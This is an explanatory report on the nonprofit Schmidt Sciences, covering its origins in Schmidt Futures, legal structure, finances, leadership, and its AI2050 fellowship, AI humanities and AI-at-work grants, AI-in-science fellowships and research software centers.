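# Schmidt Sciences: leadership, mission and AI programs

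## Origins, mission and leadership

Schmidt Sciences is a nonprofit organization that funds scientific research. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt, a philanthropist and investor, launched it in January 2024. The computer scientist Stuart Feldman has been its president since then. The organization makes its grants through five centers: AI and Advanced Computing, Astrophysics and Space, Biosciences, Climate, and Science Systems. The AI center funds fellowships, the use of AI in other fields, studies of AI in the workplace, and research on AI safety.

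### Out of Schmidt Futures

Much of this work is older than the organization. In 2017 the Schmidts founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture that "finds and connects talented people across fields, generations, and geographies" (Schmidt Futures, *Frequently asked questions*). Schmidt Futures (2022) explained its reasoning in a fact sheet for potential partners, saying that the hardest problems call for risks that governments and businesses cannot take alone. Science was only part of its work. In *Schmidt Futures*, a set of slides for a National Academies board on research data, Feldman (2020) listed four areas: Scientific Knowledge, Technology and Society, Shared Prosperity, and a cross-cutting talent area that included a worldwide search for gifted 15- to 17-year-olds.

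Schmidt Futures changed its leadership shortly before its science work moved to a separate organization. Axios' *First look* (2023) reported in August 2023 that Eric Braverman was stepping down as chief executive to start a charity with seed money from the Schmidts. Feldman, the chief scientist, and Elizabeth Young McNally, an executive vice president, took over as co-chief executives. The best available date for the launch of Schmidt Sciences is January 17, 2024, when Axios reported on Eric Schmidt's "new science charity", according to the press list in Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates*.

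In their launch statement for Schmidt Sciences, the Schmidts described "a new charitable organization" that had grown out of the "core science work" of Schmidt Futures over the previous five years. They named Feldman president and chief scientist and listed five focus areas. Four have kept their names, and the fifth, Cross-Science Programs, now appears on the organization's home page as Science Systems.

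The statement does not list what moved, but later announcements identify some of it. AI2050, a fellowship for researchers working toward AI that benefits society, began at Schmidt Futures, which chose its 2023 senior fellows. By March 2024, Schmidt Sciences was naming the fellows. The Schmidt Science Fellows, a postdoctoral program on Feldman's 2020 slides, appear in Schmidt Sciences' news from April 2024. The press list on the site also includes a partnership between Cambridge and "Schmidt Sciences" dated January 2022, two years before an organization of that name existed. A program's appearance under the new name is therefore poor evidence of when it started.

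### Legal form and control

According to Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*, Schmidt Sciences, LLC is a nonprofit that is tax-exempt as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It is a subsidiary of a private foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Schmidt Futures is not its parent, but is operated by another subsidiary of the Fund, Schmidt Futures Projects, LLC. This structure explains why CITRIS's *Stuart Feldman*, a profile from a University of California research institute, describes Feldman as head of Schmidt Sciences "at" the Fund.

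The arrangement used to be less clear. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site critical of the Schmidts, described Schmidt Futures as an initiative of a for-profit company, Futures Action Network LLC, with money from the Fund and other Schmidt bodies. Schmidt Futures concedes the main point, acknowledging that "charitable and non-charitable capital" paid for its past activities.

Payroll data fit that account. The tax filings in ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* show that Feldman was paid $683,667 in 2024 as president of Schmidt Sciences. He is not on the compensation lists for 2018 through 2023, although the 2023 list includes people who earned less than half his 2024 pay. Another Schmidt company probably employed him before the launch. If so, the launch changed more than the name, because it put the science leadership on the payroll of a foundation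 that has to publish its accounts.

The founders remained closely tied to the organization. The Fund's 2024 filing lists Eric Schmidt, who is also president, and Wendy Schmidt as its only directors, both unpaid. Braverman was a third director until August 2023. Neither the filing data nor the FAQs mention a separate board for Schmidt Sciences, LLC, so it is unclear whether it has one. Eric Schmidt also co-chairs AI2050, according to Penn Engineering's December 2024 press release, *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI*. "Independent" can therefore only mean independent of Schmidt Futures.

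### The money

Schmidt Sciences says it relies on the support of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. It publishes no budget, and the nearest substitute is the Fund's tax return. ProPublica's extracts from the return show that the foundation has grown very quickly.

| Year | Contributions received | Charitable disbursements | Total assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $25.6 million | $30.1 million | $448 million |
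| 2019 | $106.9 million | $68.6 million | $586 million |
| 2020 | $335.3 million | $50.1 million | $1.06 billion |
| 2021 | $359.5 million | $60.2 million | $1.72 billion |
| 2022 | $23.3 million | $160.4 million | $1.12 billion |
| 2023 | $233.7 million | $254.7 million | $1.40 billion |
| 2024 | $255.3 million | $315.9 million | $1.59 billion |

Disbursements grew fivefold between 2021 and 2024, and most of that growth came before Schmidt Sciences existed. The 2024 figure includes more than grants, because a foundation may also count the cost of running its charitable programs as disbursements. Grantable's *The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* lists 379 awards totaling $244.1 million in 2024, the year Schmidt Sciences launched. Grant money rose about 25 percent from the year before and the number of awards rose 63 percent, so the average grant fell by almost a quarter,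 to $644,000.

These grant figures deserve some caution. Grantable uses AI to compile its summaries, and it says the Fund was established in 2014, although ProPublica has a 2013 return showing $279 million in contributions. Impala's *The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation*, another machine-written summary, reports the same $244.1 million going to 321 grantees, but this is weak confirmation because both summaries draw on the same return. Impala also lists the Fund as open to unsolicited proposals, while Schmidt Sciences does not accept them.

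The available figures do not show how much of the total belongs to Schmidt Sciences. The Fund houses other organizations, and its 2024 pay list includes the heads of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group concerned with technology and national security, and of Agog, which works on immersive media. The Fund's total would therefore be too high as a measure of Schmidt Sciences. But it might also leave out some money, because Schmidt Sciences applies its grant rules to any funding it "recommends from any source", which could include money from elsewhere in the Schmidts' holdings. The letters by the founders and Feldman in Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report* contain no financial totals, and Feldman wrote that the report was "not a comprehensive accounting of everything we support". Anyone who wants a yearly figure has to add up individual announcements, which often give a ceiling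 ("up to") or a sum spread over several years.

Schmidt Sciences invites applications through requests for proposals, which are public calls describing the research it wants. To limit volume, a principal investigator may submit at most two new proposals to a given call in a calendar year. The organization reviews thousands of proposals annually and reserves the right to use AI tools in evaluating them, provided the tools do not train on the submissions. By default, a grant may not pay for indirect costs, the overheads such as buildings and administration that a university normally adds to a research budget. Where an agreement does allow them, they may not exceed 10 percent of the award. The rule lets the funder's money support more research, but universities have to cover most of the overhead from other sources.

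### Three versions of the mission

The Schmidts launched the organization to support advances that "accelerate and deepen our understanding of the natural world" and to "develop solutions to global issues". Schmidt Sciences' page on its founders, *Eric and Wendy Schmidt*, still has similar wording.

Other sources now use a different mission statement. In *Braver, Newer Science*, a November 2025 staff presentation to the National Academies, Suhas Mahesh introduced Schmidt Sciences as an organization that uses promising new tools to speed up discovery, with the aim of supporting "a thriving planet". MIT News described it in the same terms the following month. The current FAQs repeat the sentence and call it the mission.

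Schmidt Sciences' *About* page now also has a vision statement, in which the organization hopes for daring, collaborative science that yields "well-researched solutions for planetary challenges". The more concrete aims listed below it are to speed up research with new technology, find scientists "pursuing hypotheses that wouldn't otherwise be funded", and bring disciplines together.

The 2024 mission put understanding for its own sake first. The current short mission sentence omits it, adds tools, and replaces "global issues" with a "thriving planet". The change in substance seems small. The five focus areas are the same apart from one new name, and the founders' letter in the *2025 Impact Report* still dwells on how life begins and whether humanity is alone in the universe. The planetary language does have at least one practical consequence. Citing the mission, Schmidt Sciences encourages,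 but does not require, grantees who buy AI computing power to consider carbon-free energy, water use and human rights when they choose a supplier.

None of the versions mentions the risks of AI, but the AI center's goals include safety. Mahesh's slides listed four: advancing the science of AI so that systems become "more robust, reliable, and safe"; making AI useful for the largest scientific problems; building shared resources such as datasets and evaluations; and helping a worldwide research community grow.

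### Stuart Feldman

Feldman trained in astrophysics and mathematics, with a bachelor's degree from Princeton and a doctorate from MIT. Programmers know him for Make, which he wrote at Bell Labs in the 1970s. Make reads a list of which files in a program depend on which others, checks what has changed since the last build, and rebuilds only the affected parts instead of the whole program. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, gave him its Software System Award in 2003, and he has served as its president. After Bell Labs, he held research and engineering posts at Bellcore, IBM and Google.

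Feldman ran the science programs at Schmidt Futures and seems to have kept the same job at Schmidt Sciences. When he joined the CITRIS advisory board, CITRIS said he was responsible for "the Scientific Knowledge programs", which meant creating fellowships, backing new research projects, and building platforms that might change how scientists work. Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Feldman* describes his role in nearly the same words, but changes his title from "Chief Scientist of Schmidt Futures" to "President of Schmidt Sciences". The page still listed him as president in late November 2026.

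Feldman's fullest public account of how to choose research is a 2020 slide deck. The first slide describes philanthropy as "a risk transfer strategy", in which a private donor bears the cost of projects that fail and the public benefits from those that succeed. He therefore favored "exceptional talent with limited track records", the people who have the most trouble winning conventional grants. He wanted partners who could contribute money, ideas or the ability to carry out a project, and he expected to launch programs and then revise them based on the results.

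"Each program is driven by a thesis", he wrote. One thesis was that much creativity goes unused because really new work is difficult and therefore risky, and it led to more than 20 small seed projects. Another was that universities must change before they can make full use of software and AI, so five universities received funding to try different approaches. A third was that shared resources can have a huge impact, which led to funding for large-scale data storage and a platform for labeling human cells. Six further projects tested whether AI could drive the outer loop of research, in fields from antibiotic discovery to catalysts.

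The approach has changed little since. In its FAQs, Schmidt Sciences promises support for "early-stage, high-risk hypotheses". In his letter for the *2025 Impact Report*, Feldman wrote that the best measure of progress lies in "people and ideas" and described what becomes possible when "researchers are trusted to pursue questions that matter". In *Fortune* (2026), Wendy Schmidt again called for philanthropy to take more risks, and urged it to fund scientists who keep AI systems "accountable, ethical and transparent".

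Schmidt Sciences prefers to fund unproven people, but its 2023 AI2050 senior fellows included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, one of the best-known researchers in the field. Its risk-taking is also hard to check from outside. A funder that backs risky projects should have a fair number of failures, but Feldman describes the impact report as a set of highlights. The report can show that some risky projects succeeded, but not how many were funded or whether another funder would have supported them anyway.

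By late 2025 at least one member of his staff, Mahesh, had a newer concern, the enormous sums of private capital flowing into AI. In his slides, Mahesh asked whether academic AI research risked becoming irrelevant and how a philanthropy should reassess its opportunities. A donor adds nothing by taking on the risk of research that companies would fund anyway. Mahesh's candidates for philanthropic money included better data on how AI tools for science are used and where they fail, and ways to keep those tools from falling under private control.

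### The AI center's staff

Mark Greaves runs the AI center. Schmidt Sciences' *Mark Greaves* gives his title as Executive Director, AI and Advanced Computing, and the Fund's filing shows pay of $452,088 for 2024. He has a doctorate in philosophy from Stanford and has spent most of his career managing research programs, many of them for the US government. At DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he directed work on software agents and on the semantic web, an effort to make web data readable by machines. He then led research teams at Vulcan, the company that managed the assets of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and later held a senior AI post at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The Org's *Mark Greaves* lists him as running AI2050 at Schmidt Futures before moving to his present job in February 2024. The Org collects career details and is not a strong source, but the dates fit the launch.

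Michael Belinsky came from philanthropy. He is a director in the center, where he works on strategy, management and program design, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Mike Belinsky*. He had the same title by April 2025, according to SCAI's *Michael Belinsky* (2025), a speaker's biography from a Singapore conference on AI. He was previously a principal at the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for foundations and nonprofits, and he co-founded Instiglio, which designs aid programs that pay for results. His team at Instiglio designed India's first impact bond, which paid for girls' schooling. In an impact bond, investors pay for a social program up front and get their money back if it meets agreed targets.

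Of the three, only Peter Hase has a recent research career in the field he helps fund. Schmidt Sciences' *Peter Hase* lists him as a Senior Science Associate. He works on the Science of Trustworthy AI program, which funds technical research on AI safety, and on a program in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. He has a doctorate in computer science from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, has worked at Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, and is a visiting research scientist at Stanford.

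## The AI2050 fellowship and grants on AI in society

Schmidt Futures launched AI2050, the AI center's fellowship program, in early 2022 with a pledge of $125 million over five years from Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The center also has grant programs on AI in the humanities and on AI and jobs, and in 2026 it opened a pilot call for new kinds of computing hardware.

### The question and the hard problems

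The AI2050 program starts from an imagined 2050 in which AI "has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society", and the question is what happened and which problems people solved to get there. Working backward from success gives a funder a list of problems to fix, but it is less useful for deciding whether people should build some kinds of AI at all. Schmidt Futures traced the program partly to *The Age of AI*, a book that Eric Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher.

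Schmidt conceived the program with James Manyika, and the two co-chair it. Manyika had been an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019 and is now a senior vice president at Google. He also compiled the list of problems that guides the awards. Manyika, in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, set out ten:

1. Overcoming the scientific and technical limits of current AI, with artificial general intelligence as a possible result.
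2. Fixing the faults in safety, security and accuracy that cause harm or cost AI the public's trust.
3. Keeping increasingly powerful AI under control and aligned with human aims.
4. Using AI on great challenges such as health, climate and basic science.
5. Handling AI's economic effects.
6. Widening access to AI and participation in its development.
7. Researching and deploying AI responsibly in different settings and cultures.
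8. Managing misuse and competition among countries and companies.
9. Adapting governments, education and other institutions to AI.
10. Working out what it means to be human in the age of AI.

The second and third problems both concern safety. The second covers faults that users already encounter, such as biased or false answers and leaked data. The third covers systems so capable that a wrong goal becomes dangerous. In goal misspecification, for example, developers give a system a target that only approximates what they want, and the system keeps pursuing the target even when the two differ. The tenth problem comes from John Maynard Keynes, who predicted that people freed from economic need would have to learn how to use their freedom.

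Manyika defined "solve" broadly enough to include staying well ahead of a problem as AI advances. Almost any AI project with a social purpose fits on the list, so it is a better guide to the program's interests than to which projects it funds. The eighth problem includes races between AI companies, which is awkward because Manyika's employer is one of the competitors. Schmidt Futures promised in 2022 to update the list often, but the published version dates from June 2023.

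### Who becomes a fellow

Researchers cannot apply for the fellowship because Schmidt Sciences picks fellows from closed nominations. According to its December 2024 announcement, it chooses senior fellows for their existing contributions to the field, while early-career fellows hold postdoctoral or pre-tenure posts. Fellows receive research money, attend a yearly meeting and can get extra funds for joint projects and computing. The program's policy is to publish their work and make it open source.

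A closed process saves hundreds of people from writing unsuccessful proposals, but the selection depends on who the nominators know. MIT had five of the 25 fellows in 2024 and five of the 28 in 2026. At the launch, Schmidt Futures said it would include researchers from Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America, but of the 51 fellows named for 2023 and 2024, one worked in Africa and none in Latin America.

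### The cohorts and the pledge

The announcements report only the maximum funding fellows can receive. In 2025, for example, Schmidt Sciences described the new fellows as "eligible to receive" more than $18 million. For the 2026 cohort, which Schmidt Sciences named on October 1, the maximum is $16 million over three years, according to the University of Toronto's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery* and Kohlhaas's *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (2026).

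| Cohort | Senior fellows | Early-career fellows | Announced total | Term | Average per fellow | Average per fellow per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | unclear | unclear | – | – |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | up to $12.5 million | 2 years (early-career) | $481,000 | – |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | up to $12 million | 2 years | $480,000 | $240,000 |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | over $18 million | 3 years | $643,000 | $214,000 |
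| 2026 | 6 | 22 | up to $16 million | 3 years | $571,000 | $190,000 |

The announced total rose by half between 2024 and 2025, but most of the increase came from adding a third year to the awards. The average award per fellow grew by about a third, while the average per fellow per year fell by 11 percent. That annual average fell again in 2026, to about a fifth below its 2024 level. The mix of fellows does not explain the drop from 2024 to 2026, because senior fellows made up about a fifth of both cohorts. A longer award still has advantages, especially for a young professor who wants to take on a doctoral student.

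Averages also hide a large gap between senior and early-career fellows. For 2023, Schmidt Futures set aside up to $7 million for seven senior fellows, or $1 million each. Schmidt Sciences (2024) allocated up to $5.5 million to that year's 19 early-career fellows, with up to $300,000 each over two years. The senior fellows, about a quarter of the total, could therefore receive 56 percent of the money. Feldman's preference for talented people without long track records shows much more in the number of early-career places than in how the program divides its funds.

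The announced awards fall well short of the $125 million pledge. The four cohorts from 2023 to 2026 total about $58.5 million. If the 2022 fellows received awards at 2023 rates, they would add a little over $9 million, for an estimated $68 million, or 54 percent of the pledge. The five-year pledge period ends in early 2027, and the newest awards run until 2029. Some of the difference has presumably gone to computing, joint projects, meetings and staff, since the pledge covers the whole program, and some may be unspent.

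### What the fellows work on

Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a 2024 senior fellow, studies failures too rare for testing to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million requests. A test of 100,000 requests would almost certainly miss it, but a service handling a billion requests would produce about a hundred cases. Grosse is looking for ways to put an upper limit on the probability of such behavior even when it never appears in a test.

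Francis Bach of Inria, France's national institute for digital science, has a related project in the 2026 cohort. He plans to build an auditing layer that sits outside an AI system, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The auditor would compare the system's behavior, both in use and in controlled tests, with explicit safety constraints, so it could only catch violations of rules that have been written down. It would then determine whether the evidence supports an action or the system should gather more information or defer.

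Other projects use AI to do science. Kelly Chibale of the University of Cape Town, a 2023 senior fellow, is working on drug discovery that accounts for the genetic diversity of African populations. Sendhil Mullainathan, who holds posts in economics and computer science at MIT, joined in 2026 and wants to translate patterns that AI can detect into testable theories (Moore and Halpern, 2026, *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*). A model can predict an outcome accurately even when nobody knows which features of the data it relies on. Restating the pattern as a hypothesis would let researchers test it on new data or in an experiment, and perhaps learn why the prediction works.

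The program also supports work outside science. Stephanie Dinkins, an artist at Stony Brook University, joined the 2023 cohort, which included work on art installations that engage communities with AI. The UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* describes a 2026 project on how AI could reshape human values.

Plans are easier to find than results, because the announcements come before the work. The clearest outcome is Liquid AI, a company that Daniela Rus of MIT has established since becoming one of the first five fellows. She works on liquid neural networks, small networks that can keep learning from new input after their initial training. Jacob Steinhardt, an early-career fellow from 2023, co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Schmidt Sciences has pointed to both as examples of fellows' achievements. Neither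 is strong evidence of the fellowship's effect, because Rus was already developing liquid networks when Schmidt Futures chose her, and both researchers might have founded their organizations without it.

Independent assessment is scarce, and much of the coverage comes from universities announcing their own winners. An exception is a January 2025 article by Inside Philanthropy, which Schmidt Sciences lists under the title "AI2050: Eric and Wendy Schmidt's Optimistic AI Research Fellowship". Eric Schmidt expressed similar optimism later that year in a statement that The American Bazaar reprinted, calling AI "underhyped", especially in its potential to benefit humanity. But at the launch in 2022 he warned of unintended consequences like those of social media, and in October 2026 he praised researchers willing to "confront risks before they become crises".

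### AI in the humanities

In 2025 the AI center began making awards through its Humanities and AI Virtual Institute (HAVI), which Brent Seales of the University of Kentucky leads. The first two went to the Sorbonne, for a study of the paintings of Eugène Delacroix, and to EduceLab, a facility that uses AI and imaging to examine cultural artifacts. In December 2025, after several stages of review by its staff and outside experts, Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced a much larger round of $11 million for up to 23 teams, or about $478,000 per team. One of the larger awards was $600,000 for tools that help scholars compare historical documents in several Eurasian languages, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Research team awarded Schmidt Sciences grant for AI humanities project*.

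Schmidt Sciences had a technical reason for the program as well as a cultural one. AI developers train their models mostly on huge amounts of recent text in modern languages and on flat images. Humanities scholars often work with a few damaged or ambiguous sources, in languages with few surviving texts, or with three-dimensional objects. Better tools for such material could also help in other fields where data are scarce.

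Several teams are trying to make historical sources more accessible. Nikolaus Weichselbaumer's group in Mainz wants to transcribe historical shorthand automatically, which could make millions of pages in European archives readable. An Oxford team led by Tobias Reinhardt will use imaging to read papyrus scrolls without unrolling them. In projects like these, scholars can at least check some of the output against passages they can already read.

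Other teams want to use models to study the past, and their results will be harder to verify. Ruth Ahnert's group at Queen Mary University of London will train small language models on writing from particular periods and see when a model is "surprised". A text is more surprising if the model gave its words a lower probability. A jump in surprise during a period of rapid technological change might reveal a shift in literary language, but it might also mean that the training texts left out a genre. At Cornell, Matthew Wilkens's team will build tests of whether models faithfully reflect a given culture or era, and then use the models for experiments on historical questions. Such experiments appeal to historians because they normally have only observational evidence, but nobody from the period can confirm a model's answers.

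Schmidt Sciences opened the next call on the day it announced the 23 teams. Granted AI (2026), a grants database, lists two levels of award. New collaborations and early experiments could receive $100,000 to $299,999, while teams with results from a pilot could ask for $300,000 to $800,000 to expand. Ideally, each proposal would have one lead from the humanities and one from AI, and address a question that matters to both fields. This is a sensible way to avoid projects in which one side only supplies the data or the software.

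In October 2026, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for "one of the world's largest AI and humanities research programs". The program is probably HAVI itself rather than a single grantee, and the money is probably HAVI's second large round of funding. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Sarah Lang's AXIS Project Receives 2026 HAVI Funding* supports that reading, since it describes one of the projects chosen for 2026.

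### AI and jobs

The center spends less on studying how AI affects employment. In January 2026, Schmidt Sciences (2026) announced just over $3 million for 19 studies through its AI at Work program, each capped at $200,000. About 6 percent of the more than 300 applicants succeeded. The reviewers included the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, John List, Ioana Marinescu and David Autor, who was also an AI2050 senior fellow. Several winners are still doctoral candidates, so the program is closer to Feldman's idea of betting on unproven people than the senior fellowships are.

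Many of the studies are randomized controlled trials. Companies that adopt AI early tend to differ from others, for instance in size or management, so researchers cannot isolate AI's effect by simply comparing the two groups. If they assign the tool at random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else. Hyunjin Kim of the business school INSEAD will study a randomized rollout of AI to more than 1.2 million businesses in Southeast Asia. In Sierra Leone, Joseph Levine and Johanna Barop of Oxford will test how access to an AI model by text message affects people's work in poor communities with weak internet connections.

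Trials inside companies mostly follow people who work there. If AI makes one firm more productive and a competitor then lays off staff, a trial at the first firm will miss the losses. Two of the other projects may help to measure such effects. Simon Quach of the University of Southern California will use bank and credit card records to see how Uber and Lyft drivers fare when Waymo's driverless taxis compete with them. Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto will link a large survey of companies' AI use to US employment records going back to 2017. Because the companies were not randomly assigned to use AI, she will have to separate its effect from those of other differences between companies that use it and companies that don't.

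The fieldwork was planned to last two years, so full results are unlikely before 2028. Since AI systems change substantially within months, some trials will produce results for tools that employers have already replaced. Findings about how workers and managers adapt may stay useful longer than estimates of a particular tool's effect on productivity.

Schmidt Sciences then issued a second call with an April 2026 deadline. Applicants needed to submit only a CV and a short expression of interest for $10,000 awards to prepare a full proposal, according to Granted AI. The money could pay for travel and the legal work of arranging access to an organization's data. Those costs can stop a junior economist before a study begins, so a small grant at that stage might help more than its size suggests.

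### A pilot for unconventional hardware

The center's call on computing hardware, open from February to April 2026, sought chips that run AI with far less energy or delay. *Unconventional Compute* argues that standard processors are nearing the physical limits of manufacturing. Schmidt Sciences is interested in analog machines, which compute with physical quantities such as voltage or light instead of ones and zeros.

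One of its examples is a resistive crossbar, a grid of wires with an adjustable electrical component at each crossing. Each component's setting stores one of a neural network's weights, the numbers the network learned in training. When the inputs arrive as voltages, the current through each crossing is the input multiplied by the weight, and the currents add up along the wire. The grid therefore does in one physical step the multiplication and addition that make up most of a neural network's work, without moving the weights in and out of memory.

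Analog components are less accurate because they are noisy and their settings drift over time. Neural networks can often tolerate imprecise arithmetic, which is why Schmidt Sciences sees an opportunity in them. It also wants researchers to design training methods together with the hardware, for example by adding noise during training so that a network learns to work despite it.

Granted AI reported that applicants could seek $50,000 to $150,000 for six to 12 months, or $150,000 to $750,000 for 12 to 18 months. Schmidt Sciences wants the winners to beat graphics processors at particular tasks where power, speed or space is limited, and to do it on real problems instead of "toy metrics". It does not expect them to replace those processors in data centers. Strong evidence from the pilot could lead to a much larger investment. No awards from the call appear in Schmidt Sciences' news list, which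 runs to October 2026.

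## AI for science and the other science centers

Schmidt Sciences also pays researchers in fields such as chemistry, climate science and astronomy to use AI in their own work. The two main programs fund postdoctoral researchers who learn AI methods while doing their own science, and software engineers who turn laboratory code into something other people can use. Neither program belongs to the AI center, so a good deal of Schmidt Sciences' AI work happens outside it. *Awardees*, the organization's directory of grantees, lists the postdoctoral fellows under Science Systems, which also houses the software program.

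### Training scientists in AI

The Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Fellowship supports about 160 postdoctoral fellows and 20 faculty fellows a year at nine universities. Schmidt Sciences created the fellowship because it considers the adoption of AI in research "slow, unevenly distributed, and inconsistent".

The host universities run their own competitions. The University of Toronto's *Call for Proposals* requires applicants to have a recent doctorate in the natural sciences or engineering and a Toronto professor willing to supervise them. If that professor is not an expert in AI, they also need a second supervisor who is. Applicants write a three-page research proposal and a one-page plan for learning AI. Applications for the current round closed on October 5, 2026, and the winners will start between May 2027 and January 2028. Each receives a salary of C$85,000 a year for two years,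 plus some money for travel and training. Supervisors must find the money for materials and fieldwork.

Applicants don't need experience with AI. The training plan counts for only 10 percent of the score, while the quality of the research and the strength of the candidate count for 35 percent each. The remaining 20 percent is for the fit between fellow, supervisors and university. AI comes into the other criteria too, but the competition mostly rewards people who are already good at their own science. Toronto also excludes projects whose main purpose is to develop new AI tools, though a chemist could use a neural network to look for a better catalyst.

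Schmidt Sciences' announcements don't include a total cost for the program, but the universities' terms allow a rough estimate. The University of Oxford expects to host about 55 fellows over six years, for a total of 110 years of research. That is about 18 fellows at a time, and nine universities of that size would have about 165. The figure of 160 is therefore probably the number of fellows at any one time, not the number who start each year. The University of Chicago's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Fellowship* (2025) lists a salary of $87,418. At that rate, 160 salaries would cost $14 million a year before benefits and training, although Toronto pays less. The program is therefore probably about as large as AI2050, the AI center's best-known program, whose 2025 and 2026 cohorts together average about $11 million a year.

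The fellowship program's effect is harder to estimate, because many young scientists would have taken up AI in the last few years without a fellowship, and those who apply are presumably the keenest to use it. Toronto's committee scores every application out of five, so Schmidt Sciences could compare fellows who scored just high enough with applicants who narrowly missed, and see whether the two groups use AI differently a few years later.

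### Software engineers for laboratories

Scientists write a lot of software, but few of them have learned how to make it reliable. A doctoral student may write a program for one paper and then leave, and nobody else can run it. To address this, Schmidt Futures created the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software in January 2022, a network of engineering centers at Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins and the University of Washington. Schmidt Futures committed $40 million, or $2 million a year for five years to each center, according to GeekWire's *University of Washington joins $40M campaign to enlist more software engineers*. Georgia Tech reported a slightly larger grant of $11 million and planned to hire about six engineers.

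The funder chose the universities, and each university hires its own staff. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Virtual Institute for Scientific Software*, a center has a faculty director, an engineering lead and a team of research software engineers with backgrounds in both software and science. They work with researchers on code meant to last several years. Much of the work starts from a prototype that is already useful but that the people who wrote it cannot scale up or maintain.

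The Cambridge center's FTorch library began this way, when one research team asked how to put a machine-learning model inside a climate model. Climate models divide the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes, often tens of kilometers wide. Clouds and other features smaller than a box don't appear on the grid, so modelers approximate their effects. A neural network can learn such an approximation from detailed simulations or observations. But most large climate models are written in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s, while machine-learning researchers mostly work in Python.

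Jack Atkinson and his colleagues built a fix for that team, then noticed that other climate projects had the same problem. They made the fix more general and released it as open-source software called FTorch, which lets a Fortran program load a trained network and call it directly. At each time step, the climate model passes the conditions in a grid box to the network, which returns the estimated effect of processes too small for the grid. The modelers don't have to rewrite the network in Fortran or run a separate Python program alongside the model.

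Cambridge has a dozen engineers, and its share of the $40 million works out to about $10 million over five years. Schmidt Sciences' *Better Code for Better Climate Science* reports that several projects in its climate modeling program now use FTorch. Germany's national climate computing center and the Community Earth System Model project at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research have also adopted it. This adoption is decent evidence that the tool solves a real problem, but it doesn't show that climate projections have become more accurate.

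On the original schedule, funding for the four centers ends around early 2027. Schmidt Sciences' news list has no announcement of a renewal. A lapse in funding would matter more for software than for most research, because a library like FTorch stops working if nobody updates it as the programs around it change.

### Data and computing

Better software helps little in a field without enough data to train a model. In his November 2025 slides, Mahesh asked how to repeat the success of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in areas such as weather, drug discovery and the simulation of materials. AlphaFold's developers could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling for decades. Mahesh estimated that such an archive requires about 100,000 experiments, and few fields can pay for that many. In some cases money would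 not be enough, because researchers cannot collect good experimental data, as with many catalyst surfaces, or because the problem involves processes on very different scales of length and time.

Mahesh also wanted AI tools that laboratory scientists would choose to use. His test for a tool was whether a graduate student would put down the pipette and start up a cloud computer instead. His list of subjects to explore in 2026 included AI for scientific simulation.

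Schmidt Sciences is now linked to an Anthropic program that gives scientists free credits for using Claude models. On October 28, 2026, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 partners in the program. Schmidt Sciences includes the announcement in its own AI news but doesn't list a sum. It probably helps connect researchers with the program. Anthropic provides the credits, so they should not count as Schmidt Sciences grants.

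Anthropic launched the program in May 2025, offering researchers up to $20,000 each in credits over six months, according to BusinessGhana's *Anthropic launches a program to support scientific research*. It focused on biology at first. In August 2026, Anthropic opened it to projects in other fields, including ones that need a lot of computing, according to *Expanding our support for scientists*. The company also offered 10,000 scientists a free or discounted one-year subscription.

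Free access helps scientists who could not otherwise afford a leading model, but it also raises Mahesh's worry about private control of scientific tools. A research group that builds its methods around one company's model depends on that company's prices and decisions, and others may be unable to repeat the analysis after the company retires the model. If AI companies are already giving access away, a philanthropist's money will probably do more good in training, shared data and open software.

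### The other four centers

In Astrophysics and Space, Eric and Wendy Schmidt will fund a space telescope and three observatories on the ground, according to press reports in January 2026. The space telescope, Lazuli, will have a mirror in the three-meter class, compared with 2.4 meters for Hubble, and could launch by 2029. According to the Schmidt Observatory System, as the four are now called, Lazuli will be able to respond to events in the sky within hours. On the ground, the Argus Array will in effect film the night sky, the Deep Synoptic Array will make radio images in real time, and LFAST will gather light for spectroscopy, which splits light into its wavelengths to reveal, for instance, what a star is made of. Astronomers will use AI mainly to analyze the data. For example, one of the first five winners of FirstLight awards, which give early access to the telescopes, will use AI to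 look for dwarf galaxies, according to Dartmouth's *Burçin Mutlu-Pakdil Wins Schmidt Sciences Award to Hunt Dwarf Galaxies With AI* (2026).

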